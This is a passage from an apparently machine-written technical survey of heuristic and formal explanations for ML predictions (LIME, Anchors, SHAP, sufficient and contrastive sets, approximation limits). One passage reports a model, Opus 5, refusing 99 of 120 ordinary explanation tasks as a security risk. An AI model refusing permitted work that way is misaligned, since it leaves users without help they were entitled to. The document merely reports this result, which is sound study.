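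| Dataset | Instances | LIME: optimistic | LIME: pessimistic | LIME: realistic | Anchors: optimistic | Anchors: pessimistic | Anchors: realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| compas | 778 | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
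| german | 1,000 | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Anchors rules were insufficient for 3.0% of the instances in *lending* and for 99.7% in *german*. Redundant features were a minor problem by comparison. Anchors did worse than LIME on four of the five datasets, although its designers created it partly to improve on LIME.

The comparison favours LIME, however, because its user must specify how many features to report. The researchers used the size of a subset-minimal explanation that XPlainer had already computed for the same prediction, but an ordinary user would have to guess. Even with this advantage, LIME usually selected the wrong features.

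When LIME's result was pessimistic, its list would still have been sufficient with a feature removed, so a shorter explanation existed than the one that had set the target size. This happened for about a fifth of the instances in *compas*.

The next table compares the average number of features in the Anchors rules with the numbers after XPlainer repaired or trimmed them.

| Dataset | Features in total | Anchors | Subset-minimal | Smallest |
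|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 12 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| lending | 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| recidivism | 15 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| compas | 11 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| german | 21 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

In *german*, the Anchors rules averaged 2.2 features, compared with 9.0 for subset-minimal explanations and 6.3 for the smallest explanations. Every sufficient set that XPlainer found for *german* had at least three features. *Lending* is the exception in both tables, probably because one or two features usually determine the model's prediction, so a heuristic has few necessary features to miss.

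On models of this size, validating an explanation took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average, about as long as producing it. Repairing an explanation to make it subset-minimal took up to 8 seconds on average, and finding a smallest one took up to 63 seconds. Both took longest on *german*.

### How many exceptions does a failed rule have?

XPlainer's test counts a rule as optimistic if it has even one exception. This is a stricter standard than that of Anchors, whose default precision target is 95%. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) therefore measured how common the exceptions were.

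The experiments used binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all either −1 or 1, so the whole network can be written as true/false conditions. A model counter estimates how many inputs satisfy such conditions, whereas a SAT solver looks for just one. To estimate a rule's precision, the number of inputs that match the rule and get the same prediction is divided by the number of all inputs that match the rule.

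The networks in the experiment had about 25 units per layer and required between 80,000 and 290,000 conditions. Exact counting was not feasible, so the researchers used an approximate counter. It guarantees only that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least four-fifths of the time. Earlier studies found a typical error of about 4%, and the results depend on the counter being about that accurate here.

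The researchers computed Anchors rules for 300 random instances from each of three datasets. Anchors reported an average precision of over 0.99. The table shows the average difference between the reported precision and the precision found by counting.

| Dataset | Difference over all inputs | Difference near the instance |
|---|---|---|
| lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |

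If we subtract the differences from 0.99, we find that the rules were right for roughly 86% of matching inputs in *lending*, 74% in *recidivism* and 65% in *adult*. An *adult* rule that looked almost certain was therefore wrong for about a third of the inputs it covered.

Anchors is meant to describe the model's behaviour near the instance, so the researchers also counted only inputs that differed from the instance in at most half of the features outside the rule. The differences shrank, especially for *adult*, but did not disappear. This definition of "near" is broad. With ten yes/no features outside the rule, for example, it would include 62% of all inputs that match the rule.

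The two precision figures also measure different things. Anchors samples altered versions of real records, so common values appear more often, whereas the counter gives every combination of values the same weight. A reported precision of 0.99 could be accurate for Anchors' samples and still be far too high for the whole input space. The experiment shows how much the figure depends on the choice of inputs, but not how much of the difference comes from sampling errors.

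The last few per cent of precision also matter for a theoretical reason. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), a rule with a precision of exactly 1 is always informative about the model, while a rule with a lower precision may not be. With a perfect rule, a user knows the prediction for every input that matches, but with a precision of 0.99, any matching input could be an exception.

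An insufficient explanation might still name important features. Marques-Silva and colleagues tested this on naive Bayes classifiers, which are simple enough for a program to list all the subset-minimal explanations of many predictions. They counted how often each feature appeared in these explanations. For an Anchors rule with three features, for example, they checked how many were among the three most common. For SHAP, they compared the five highest-scoring features with the five most common.

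On the two datasets the researchers reported, *adult* and a collection of spam emails, both tools mostly chose common features. But in more than 2,000 cases, the Anchors rule contained none of them. This may indicate an error but doesn't prove one, because a sufficient explanation can consist of features that appear in few other explanations. The researchers themselves describe the measure as heuristic.

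### Counterexamples that could never occur

The main objection to all these tests is that they count impossible inputs as counterexamples. A solver may reject an explanation because the model makes a different prediction for an applicant listed as both unmarried and a husband. No bank will receive such an application, so the counterexample has no practical importance.

In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022), Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues repeated the test with such inputs excluded. They used a program to search each dataset for if-then rules without exceptions, such as "if the relationship is husband, then the status is married". They added these rules to the constraints, so the solver could return only counterexamples that obeyed every rule.

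A rule found in the data can make an insufficient explanation sufficient. In one of their examples, a simple model predicts a high income for anyone who is married. Otherwise, it predicts a low income for men whose relationship is anything but "husband", and a high income for everyone else. It therefore predicts a low income for a separated man whose relationship is "not in family". The explanation "male and not in family" is insufficient over the whole input space, because the model would predict a high income for a married man who matched it. But the data contain the rule "if male and not in family, then separated", which excludes the married man and makes the explanation sufficient.

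The main experiment covered decision lists (ordered if-then rules like the ones in the example), boosted trees and binarized neural networks, using 62 versions of 24 public datasets. The table shows the average share of explanations that were sufficient, before and after excluding impossible inputs.

| Explainer | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
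| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchors | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

The objection is therefore largely right about Anchors. On boosted trees, for example, the share of insufficient rules fell from 86% to 27%. But 27% is still far too high for anyone relying on an individual explanation, and LIME failed much more often.

SHAP's high scores are harder to interpret because Yu and colleagues counted every feature whose score supported the prediction as part of the explanation, for both SHAP and LIME. This can produce a long list, which is more likely to be sufficient. The researchers trimmed the correct explanations from all three tools and found that the vast majority contained redundant features, often many. In the 2019 study's terms, these explanations were pessimistic. A user who looked only at SHAP's top three features would be relying on a shorter explanation, which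 this experiment did not test.

The results also depend on the if-then rules being true. On average, a rule held for more than 99% of records that the program had not seen, but there were about 2,000 rules per dataset. If each rule fails for just under 1% of records, a new record violates more than ten of them on average, although the failures may be concentrated in a few datasets. The rule about separated men, for example, holds in a table of six people, but a man who has never married can also live outside a family. The error does no harm here because the model's prediction depends only on whether he is married. In other cases, a false rule could rule out a real counterexample and make an insufficient explanation look correct. Yu and colleagues partly address this with an algorithm that lists the rules an explanation relies on, so that a person can reject any that look wrong.

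Excluding impossible inputs can also shorten guaranteed explanations, as Gorji and Rubin proved. However, it tends to lengthen contrastive sets, because it rules out some changes that would flip the prediction. The table shows the average size of the smallest sets for the boosted trees.

| Dataset | Smallest explanation | Smallest contrastive set |
|---|---|---|
| adult | 5.02 → 2.84 | 1.10 → 2.13 |
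| compas | 3.91 → 3.09 | 1.06 → 1.15 |
| lending | 1.99 → 1.80 | 1.00 → 2.04 |
| recidivism | 6.04 → 4.04 | 1.17 → 1.67 |

The change was much larger for some individual predictions. For one prediction by a binarized network, a guaranteed explanation required 17 features over the whole input space, but only two when impossible inputs were excluded. So part of the extra length of guaranteed explanations comes from covering impossible inputs.

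The longer contrastive sets are more realistic, because advice to change a single feature can be impossible to follow. In the example of the separated man, changing only his status to "married" would flip the prediction but break the rule about men who are not in a family. The change becomes possible if his relationship changes too.

Heuristic explainers have the same problem with impossible inputs, since they also run the model on artificial data. In *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues (2022) built CLIME, a version of LIME that samples only inputs allowed by the user's constraints. They tried it on a model that predicts whether a bank's clients will take out a term deposit. One constraint was that a client the bank has never contacted cannot have a value for time since the last contact. For one client, adding the constraints replaced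 two of the five most important features, "number of previous contacts" and "outcome of the previous campaign", with "contacts in this campaign" and "has a loan".

CLIME can also estimate how often its simple formula and the model choose the same class, within a margin of error that the user sets. Unlike XPlainer's test, this doesn't require access to the model's internals. But it measures average agreement, so it cannot prove that an explanation has no exceptions. The user also has to specify the constraints correctly. The bank example wrongly assumed that every student is unmarried and under 35.

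### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The experiments described so far used small models and tool versions current between 2019 and 2022. Newer studies have mostly reached similar conclusions with different tests.

In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025), Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva looked for Anchors rules that contradict each other. A solver can detect a conflict from the rules alone by finding an input that satisfies the conditions of both. At least one of the two rules must then be insufficient. The creators of Anchors had considered such conflicts unlikely. Siala and colleagues reran the original Anchors experiments on *adult*, *recidivism* and *lending* with four types of model, and found conflicting rules in every case.

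*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) tested Anchors on neural networks that classify images. It also tested SIS, another heuristic that searches for a small sufficient set of pixels. The table shows how many of the explanations for 100 images were sufficient.

| Images | Anchors | SIS |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 25% | 22% |
| Everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 3% | 0% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 17% | 6% |

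In this test, the pixels outside the explanation could change only within a set distance of their original values. Every counterexample was therefore close to a real image, which partly answers the objection about impossible inputs. Allowing larger changes could only have lowered the percentages. However, the solver searches for the most damaging combination of small changes, which a camera would rarely produce by chance. Anchors took about a second or less per image, while the paper's own method, which guarantees sufficiency, took between two minutes and nearly three hours on average.

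An explainer may score low because some inputs have no sufficient set, which can happen when inputs vary in size. For graphs and strings, *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* shows that a single pair of inputs can make it impossible for any explainer to be sufficient throughout the task. A test on graphs should therefore first establish what score is achievable.

*Extending XReason* (2025) compared how SHAP, LIME and a method with guarantees rank the features of a model that detects network attacks. The average correlation with the guaranteed method's rankings was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Individual results for LIME ranged from −0.70 to 0.72. A low correlation is weaker evidence of failure than a failed sufficiency test, because two rankings can differ a lot even if the top features of each would force the prediction.

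Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, used an exact test to check explanations written by language models. The task was to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request from an AI agent. The policy uses ten features, such as the tool the agent wants to use and whether the data include passwords. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every subset-minimal explanation by running the policy on all of them.

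The language models did not see the policy, but they had 30 turns to submit altered requests or ask whether a set of features was sufficient. The table sorts the answers into the same categories as the 2019 study. It includes the small commercial models Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and a version of the open model Qwen3-4B that the researchers trained on 2,000 examples of the deletion algorithm.

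| Model | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 6% | 78% | 16% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 17% | 58% |
| Haiku 4.5, told to remove unnecessary features | 17% | 8% | 75% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, same policy as in training | 2% | 6% | 92% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, three other policies | 6% | 46% | 48% |

Unlike Anchors, Flash-Lite nearly always gave sufficient explanations, but they usually named too many features. A one-sentence instruction to remove any unneeded feature raised its share of realistic explanations from 16% to 43%, and also helped Haiku. The trained model had learned a routine that suited one policy. On other policies, its answers were still sufficient but often included unnecessary features. With the same instruction, Haiku was right in all 47 cases on those policies, most of which had fewer features.

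Larger models are harder to judge from this experiment. Opus 5 was right every time it answered, but it refused 99 of the 120 requests as a security risk, and the 21 it accepted were easier than average. Sonnet 5 was right in only 50% of cases, mainly because it often replied in the wrong format. Its valid answers were right 92% of the time.

All these models could use an exact checker to test whether a set was sufficient, which LIME, SHAP and Anchors cannot do. With it, the deletion algorithm always finds a subset-minimal explanation in ten checks.

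## How much longer than the smallest explanation are the ones that can be computed?

For small neural networks, subset-minimal explanations are on average less than one feature longer than the smallest ones. In the worst case, the difference has no limit, and a method can return a hundred features when one would be enough. For larger networks, finding the smallest explanation usually takes too long, so researchers calculate a lower bound on its size.

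### Measuring the gap

The size gap is how much larger a sufficient set S is than the smallest explanation S* of the same prediction. It can be a difference, |S| − |S*|, or a ratio, |S| / |S*|. In the model x3 OR (x1 AND x2) from earlier, with all features at 1, the explanation {x1,x2} has one more feature than {x3}, and the ratio is 2. The difference is the number of extra features a person has to read. The ratio makes it easier to compare models with different numbers of features, so most theorems use it.

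The difference and the ratio are meaningful only for sufficient sets. The Anchors rule for the pit viper is wrong, but it scores better than the smallest explanation because it has four features instead of six. Its difference is −2 and its ratio is 0.67. An insufficient set can also have a ratio of exactly 1. In the three-feature model, {x1} is as short as {x3} but doesn't force the prediction.

Both explanations also have to concern the same model. In their 2018 paper on abduction, Ignatiev and colleagues compared explanations across models. Shih and colleagues' classifier had inferred a congressman's party from voting data, and explanations of that prediction needed at least nine votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data. Their explanations for the same congressman had only three to five votes, which they present as an improvement on the state of the art.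 But nine votes was already the minimum for the older classifier, so no method could have shortened that explanation. The new explanations were shorter because the networks needed fewer votes to settle the prediction.

### Nine datasets with a known gap

The same paper measured this properly in the experiment with small networks described earlier. The 12 datasets had 164 to 691 records each. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to explain every record twice, once with the deletion algorithm and once with the hitting-set method. The hitting-set method succeeded on nine of the datasets. The table shows the average number of features in each kind of explanation. The last column divides the total number of features by the average smallest size, which gives the highest possible ratio.

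| Dataset | Features | Subset-minimal | Smallest | Difference | Ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 9 | 7.82 | 7.68 | 0.14 | 1.02 | 1.17 |
| cleveland | 13 | 9.23 | 8.92 | 0.31 | 1.03 | 1.46 |
| breast-cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 4.86 | 0.29 | 1.06 | 1.85 |
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 7.89 | 0.73 | 1.09 | 1.65 |
| spect | 22 | 7.31 | 6.44 | 0.87 | 1.14 | 3.42 |
| heart-statlog | 13 | 8.13 | 7.09 | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.83 |
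| glass2 | 9 | 5.20 | 4.51 | 0.69 | 1.15 | 2.00 |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 9.39 | 2.03 | 1.22 | 2.02 |
| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 4.62 |

Across the nine datasets, the subset-minimal explanations were on average 0.8 features longer than the smallest ones. Many of them must already have been as short as possible. The gap for a single prediction is a whole number, so an average gap of 0.14 in *glass* means that at most about 14% of the records had any gap. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 30% for *breast-cancer* and *cleveland*, but no limit for *hepatitis*, where the average gap was two features.

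With the faster of the two solvers, a smallest explanation took on average between 2 and 48 times as long to compute as a subset-minimal one. The largest increase was for the *hepatitis* dataset, from 0.06 to 2.89 seconds. The slowest single record, in *cleve*, took 39 seconds. Ignatiev and colleagues concluded that the overall advantage of the smallest explanations "seems questionable".

Their reported averages overstate the gap. Subset-minimal explanations contained 60.5% of the features on average and smallest explanations 52.6%, a difference of about eight percentage points, but the first figure covers all 12 datasets and the second only the nine in the table. On those nine, subset-minimal explanations contained about 58% of the features, so the difference was less than six points.

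The three missing datasets have 14, 25 and 32 features and include the two largest in the experiment, so the gap is unknown where it could have been largest. It could be even larger for the images of handwritten digits. Their subset-minimal explanations contained 64% of the 784 pixels on average, or about 500, and the hitting-set method failed on every image.

The last column of the table explains part of the result. An explanation can't have more features than the instance, so the ratio has to be low when the smallest explanation already contains most of them. In *glass*, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.17. In seven of the nine datasets, the smallest explanation for at least one record included all its features, so no explanation for that record could be longer. But this limit doesn't explain the low ratio in *spect*, where explanations were only 14% longer than the smallest ones and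 could have been more than three times as long.

### When the gap has no limit

A simple model shows how large the gap can become. It outputs 1 when

x0 OR (x1 AND x2 AND … AND xk)

holds, and all features are 1 in the instance. This is the family of models from the first section, with one group reduced to a single feature. One subset-minimal explanation is {x0}, and the other consists of all k features from x1 to xk. The ratio between them is k, which can be as large as we like.

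The deletion algorithm rarely returns the long explanation for this model. If it frees any of x1 to xk first, the AND can no longer guarantee the output, so it has to keep x0 and can free everything else. It returns the long explanation only if it tries x0 first, which happens with probability 1 in k + 1 when the order is random. With k = 100, the longest explanation it can return has 100 features, but the average length over all orders is just under two.

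The algorithm does worse on other models. Suppose the output is 1 when x0 is 1 or when at least ten of 20 other features are 1. The smallest explanation is again {x0}. But the algorithm drops x0 if at least ten of the others are still fixed when it reaches x0, and it then ends with ten features. This happens in 11 of the 21 positions that x0 can have in the order, so a random order gives the longer explanation 52% of the time. Running the algorithm in five random orders and keeping the shortest result would reduce the chance of missing {x0} to about 4%. If the model instead requires at least ten of 1,000 other features, about 99% of orders lead to ten features, and a few more runs would hardly help.

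The gap can be just as large for models that are easy to analyse, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1. To prove that finding its smallest explanations is hard, Barceló and colleagues start from a network of points and lines. Each point becomes a feature, and each line becomes a training example in which only the features at its two ends are 1. Other examples, each with one of those two features set back to 0, belong to the opposite class. For the instance in which every feature is 0, a set of features is sufficient exactly when it is a vertex cover, meaning that it includes at least one end of every line.

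If the lines form a star, with one central point joined to k others, the centre alone is a vertex cover. The k outer points together are also a vertex cover, and none of them can be dropped. The classifier therefore has subset-minimal explanations of one feature and of k features, even though it is easy to test whether a set is sufficient.

### Bounding the gap without the smallest explanation

A method that can't find the smallest explanation may still be able to prove that no explanation is shorter than a certain length. Bassan and Katz do this by running two searches at the same time. The first is the deletion algorithm. The features it hasn't deleted always form a sufficient set, so their number is an upper bound on the size of the smallest explanation. The second search looks for small contrastive sets and uses them to calculate a lower bound. If seven features remain in the first search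 and the lower bound is five, those seven features form an explanation at most 7/5 = 1.4 times as long as the smallest one.

The lower bound has two parts. A feature that flips the prediction by itself belongs to every explanation, as the first section showed, so each one adds 1 to the bound. The second part comes from pairs of features that flip the prediction only when both change. Every explanation must include at least one feature from each pair. If we draw the features as points and the pairs as lines, the explanation has to contain a vertex cover. This gives

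lower bound = number of features that flip the prediction alone + size of the smallest vertex cover of the pairs.

A pair counts only if neither of its features flips the prediction on its own, so the two parts share no features and can be added.

In the model x3 OR (x1 AND x2) with all features at 1, changing any single feature doesn't affect the output, but changing both features in {x1,x3} or in {x2,x3} does. The feature x3 belongs to both pairs, so the smallest vertex cover has one feature and the lower bound is 0 + 1 = 1. If the deletion algorithm has found {x3}, the two bounds agree, which proves that no explanation is smaller. If it has found {x1,x2}, the ratio is 2/1, which guarantees that the explanation is at most twice as long as necessary, and in this example it is exactly twice as long.

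At the instance (1,0,0), the output is 0, and changing either x2 or x3 alone flips it. The lower bound is therefore 2 without any pairs, which equals the size of the only subset-minimal explanation, {x2,x3}.

The bound can also be useless. If a model's output depends only on whether at least ten of its 20 features are 1, and all 20 are, then 11 features must change to flip the output. No single feature or pair can flip it, so the lower bound is 0, although the smallest explanation has ten features. Bassan and Katz note that their method could also use contrastive sets of three or more features, but for this model it would need sets of 11.

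For an image of 784 pixels, finding the single features takes 784 solver calls, which are usually quick because only one pixel can change in each. Checking all pairs would take another 306,936 calls, but the search can stop early because every explanation must include at least one feature from each pair found so far, whether or not other pairs exist.

Finding the smallest vertex cover is itself NP-hard, so Bassan and Katz used a fast approximation. It takes any uncovered pair, adds both features to the cover, and repeats until every pair is covered. The result can be up to twice as large as necessary. In the three-feature model, this method would return {x1,x3} or {x2,x3}, although x3 is enough. Therefore, only half the size of such a cover is a safe lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation. A ratio calculated from the full size could make the gap between the computed explanation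 and the smallest one look smaller than it is.

The two searches also help each other. Once the second has found a feature that flips the prediction alone, the first can keep it without testing it. If the first has freed one feature of a pair, it has to keep the other. Bassan and Katz tried removing features in order of their LIME scores, starting with the lowest. A poor ranking could make the explanation longer but not incorrect, because the solver still checks every removal. If the ranking is good, many of the first features can be removed, and the method saves time by testing them in groups. After an hour, its explanations of digit images were 9.7% smaller on average than those of the 2018 deletion method with the same solver and ranking.

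Bassan and Katz tested their method on networks with two hidden layers, of 30 and 10 units. After an hour, the average ratio between the upper and lower bounds was 1.61 for handwritten digits and 1.19 for pictures of clothing. If the lower bounds are correct, the explanations of digits were on average at most 61% longer than the smallest ones. The true gap may be much smaller, because a weak lower bound also raises the ratio. The lower bound rose quickly while the search was finding single pixels and more slowly once it moved on to pairs.

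These figures come from the 100 images in each dataset about which the network was least confident. Bassan and Katz chose them because people need explanations most when a decision is unclear, and because the explanations tend to be larger. The choice probably also raised the lower bounds. When two classes have almost the same score, changing one pixel is more likely to reverse the prediction, and every such pixel raises the bound. Confident predictions may have few of these pixels, so their ratio could be much higher. A later section covers FAME, which has its own measure of the gap.

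### What no fast method can guarantee

A better method might guarantee a ratio of at most 2, for example, for every prediction, even if it never finds the smallest explanation. The quick method for vertex covers has this guarantee. Computer scientists call such a method an approximation algorithm, and the ratio it guarantees is its approximation factor. For sufficient sets, several theorems rule out good factors for any method whose running time is polynomial in the size of the model.

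Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, proved such a limit for ReLU networks, the type used in the experiments above. For a network with n inputs and any ε > 0, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor of

n^(1/2 − ε)

unless P = NP. In other words, the best factor that a fast method can guarantee grows at least about as quickly as the square root of the number of features. The theorem describes growth and doesn't give a figure for any particular network, but for a sense of scale, the square root of 784 is 28.

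The proof starts from the problem of finding the fewest conditions in a list that are enough to imply a logical formula, given that the whole list implies it. Umans showed in 1999 that this minimum is hard to approximate within a factor of nearly n, where n is the number of variables. The new proof turns the formula into a network whose explanations correspond to shortened lists of conditions.

An explanation could also include variables that are not on the list. To prevent this from helping, the network has k + 1 copies of each of those variables, and the formula must hold for every copy. An explanation with at most k features leaves at least one copy completely free, so the extra variables don't help. The copying can increase the number of inputs from n to n², in which case a factor of n for the formula is only the square root of the network's number of inputs.

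The problem would remain hard even if sufficiency tests took no time. It is hard for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems that involve one search nested inside another. Most complexity theorists believe that a polynomial number of calls to a perfect solver isn't enough to solve such problems. If they are right, no quickly computed order of removal can give the deletion algorithm a factor below this limit for all ReLU networks.

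Decision trees allow quick sufficiency tests, but Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, proved an even stronger limit for a related problem. It concerns sets that need only a certain precision, with all values of the free features equally likely. For any ε > 0, no polynomial-time method can always tell these two situations apart:

- A set of at most n^ε features has a precision of at least 1 − ε.
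- Every set with a precision of at least ε has n − n^ε features or more.

With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, for example, the method would have to distinguish a tree where ten features give 75% precision from one where even 25% precision takes at least 9,990 features. The theorem doesn't apply to fully sufficient sets, which have a precision of 1. Finding the smallest such set is also NP-hard for decision trees, but the proof of this doesn't show how closely a fast method can approximate the smallest set.

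The proof uses the same trap as the example with x0. Kozachinskiy takes a tree for which it is hard to tell whether fixing some features at 1 makes the output 1 with high probability, and adds "OR (a long AND)" to it. The all-ones instance then always has a long explanation, and a method that could approximate the shortest explanation would reveal whether there is also a short one.

The broadest result is in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, which covers neural networks and tree ensembles such as random forests. The free features take their values from a given set of records (an empirical distribution), not from the whole input space. Bassan and colleagues conclude that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an explanation of a single prediction within a bounded factor of the smallest size, even if the data consist of one record. With one record, testing a set of features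 takes a single run of the model, so all the difficulty lies in choosing which set to test.

For sufficient sets, "no bounded approximation" needs qualification. The full set of n features is always sufficient, so returning it gives a ratio of at most n, provided that the smallest explanation isn't empty. The theorem can still rule out a factor that stays constant as n grows. The paper's proof relies on the claim that it is hard to decide whether any sufficient set exists, which can't be right because the full set always is one. A small change to the construction repairs the proof.

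A logic puzzle with m yes/no variables that is not solved by setting them all to 1 or all to 0 can be turned into a model with m + N features. The model outputs 1 if the first m features solve the puzzle, or if all m + N features are 1. The instance has every feature at 1, and the single record has every feature at 0. If the puzzle has a solution, the features that are 1 in the solution are sufficient, and there are fewer than m of them. If it has no solution, only the full set of m + N features is sufficient. A method guaranteed to return at most twice the smallest number of features would return fewer than 2m in the first case and all m + N in the second. With N larger than m, the size of its answer would show whether the puzzle has a solution. The same argument works for any other fixed factor if N is large enough.

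### Explanations of a whole model

Bassan and colleagues found that the problem is easier when the explanation covers a whole model instead of one prediction. The aim is then to find a few features that determine the model's output with high probability on average over all inputs. The table illustrates the difference for the model "x1 OR x2", with all four inputs equally likely. It gives the probability that the prediction stays the same when we hold some features fixed and draw the others at random.

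| Features held | For the instance (0,1) | Average over all instances |
|---|---|---|
| none | 75% | 62.5% |
| x1 | 50% | 75% |
| x2 | 100% | 75% |
| x1, x2 | 100% | 100% |

For the single instance, holding x1 at 0 lowers the probability from 75% to 50%, because it removes one of the two ways to get the output 1. A method that adds features one at a time therefore can't rely on each step bringing it closer to the target. However, Bassan and colleagues proved that for every model, adding a feature never lowers the probability averaged over all instances.

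They also proved that if the features are independent of each other, adding a feature to a sufficient set raises the average by at least as much when more of the others are already held. In the table, for example, the first feature adds 12.5 points and the second adds 25. For contrastive sets, the pattern is reversed. A simple method that repeatedly adds the feature with the largest effect therefore has a guaranteed approximation factor.

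The factor is constant in that it doesn't grow with the number of features once the dataset is fixed, but it may not be small. For contrastive sets it grows with the logarithm of the number of records, and the relevant term is about 14 for 1,000 records. For sufficient sets another term depends on how strongly the features' effects interact. The assumption that features are independent is also demanding, since features such as age and income are usually related in real records.

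A guarantee of this kind could help a bank summarise which features its model relies on. It doesn't help an applicant understand why the model refused them, because the features that matter most on average may not be the ones that decided their case.

### A refuted hypothesis

Many results about the difficulty of computational problems depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the claim that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof that the proof checker Lean can verify, and Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers published simpler proofs within days. As the table shows, none of the limits in this section depends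 on the hypothesis. In the last row, a further result by Bassan and colleagues shows that the logarithmic factor for contrastive sets of a whole model is close to the best possible when features may depend on each other.

| Model | Task | What the theorem rules out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Sufficient set for one prediction, over all inputs | A factor of n^(1/2 − ε) | P ≠ NP |
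| Decision tree | Set with a precision below 1 for one prediction | Telling n^ε features from nearly n | SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm |
| Neural network, tree ensemble | Sufficient or contrastive set for one prediction, tested on given records | Any factor that is independent of n | P ≠ NP |
| ReLU network | Contrastive set for the whole model, tested on given records | A factor clearly better than the logarithm of the number of records | NP problems cannot be solved in time n^O(log log n) |

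Whether P equals NP is still an open question. The other two assumptions, like the refuted hypothesis, concern how quickly a computer can solve logic puzzles, but they are weaker. They would fail only if there were a quasi-polynomial algorithm, whose running time is 2 to the power of some fixed power of log n. A method that takes 2^(n/log n) steps would be fast enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but its running time grows far more quickly than any quasi-polynomial one. The refutation alone therefore does not invalidate these theorems.

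### Why the measured gaps are small

The theorems and the experiments are consistent. The theorems show that every fast method does badly on some models, and the proofs construct those models by encoding a logic problem in a classifier. Ignatiev and colleagues measured an average over ordinary records, for networks they had trained on data. The theorems allow the deletion algorithm to do well on such networks.

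The theorems also describe what happens as the number of features grows, but the nine datasets have at most 22 features, few enough that the smallest explanation can often be computed. The measurements include only datasets for which the search finished, so they may leave out the kind of model for which computable explanations are much longer than the smallest one.

The gap may grow with the number of features. The average ratio was 1.08 in the six datasets with 9 or 13 features and 1.22 in the three with 16 to 22. The boosted trees in the previous section fit this pattern, with no gap for *lending*, which has nine features, and a ratio of 1.43 for *german*, which has 21. This is weak evidence, because the datasets differ in many other ways. But the smallest explanations for the datasets with more features also contained a smaller share of the features, which left more room for a gap.

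For a model with about 20 features, a subset-minimal explanation will probably be one or two features longer than the smallest one on average, and an exact search can often find the smallest in seconds. The results on small datasets are a poor guide to models with hundreds of features. For these models, a user can run the deletion algorithm with several feature orders, keep the shortest result and calculate a lower bound for that prediction. If the bound equals the length of the explanation, no shorter one exists and the user can stop searching. If the bound is much lower, either a shorter explanation exists or the bound is weak, and finding out which requires more computation.

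## What must be given up to make a guaranteed explanation shorter?

Even the smallest sufficient set can be too long for a person to take in, and the only way to shorten it further is to weaken the guarantee or give less detail. One option is to allow exceptions, so that the named features preserve the prediction with high probability instead of always. Another is to limit the guarantee to inputs close to the instance. A third is to name groups of features instead of single ones, which keeps the guarantee but makes the explanation less specific. All three can shorten an explanation a lot, but readers can then conclude less from it.

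Some explanations cannot be short unless we give up certainty. Explaining the congressman's party took at least nine votes, and the smallest explanations of the boosted trees for *german* averaged 6.3 features. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a more extreme case. A linear model has 1,000 yes/no features, the first with a weight of 1,000 and the others with a weight of 1 each. It outputs 1 when the weighted sum is at least 1,250, and all features are 1 in the instance. Every sufficient set must include the first feature and at least 250 others, so the smallest has 251. But if we fix only the first feature and set the others by coin flips, the output stays at 1 with a probability above 0.999999. Accepting a risk of less than one in a million therefore shortens the explanation from 251 features to one.

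### Allowing exceptions

A probabilistic explanation has a threshold δ between 0 and 1. A set S of features qualifies when

P( f(z) = f(x), given that zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S ) ≥ δ,

where z comes from a stated distribution. The probability on the left is the precision of S. If every input has some chance of occurring, δ = 1 gives the ordinary definition of a sufficient set.

In the model x3 OR (x1 AND x2) at (1,1,1), {x1} has a precision of 75% when all inputs are equally likely, so it qualifies as a probabilistic explanation with δ = 0.75. It is one feature shorter than the sufficient set {x1,x2}. However, changing x2 and x3 reverses the prediction while x1 stays the same. This can happen because a probabilistic explanation, unlike a sufficient set, need not share a feature with every contrastive set.

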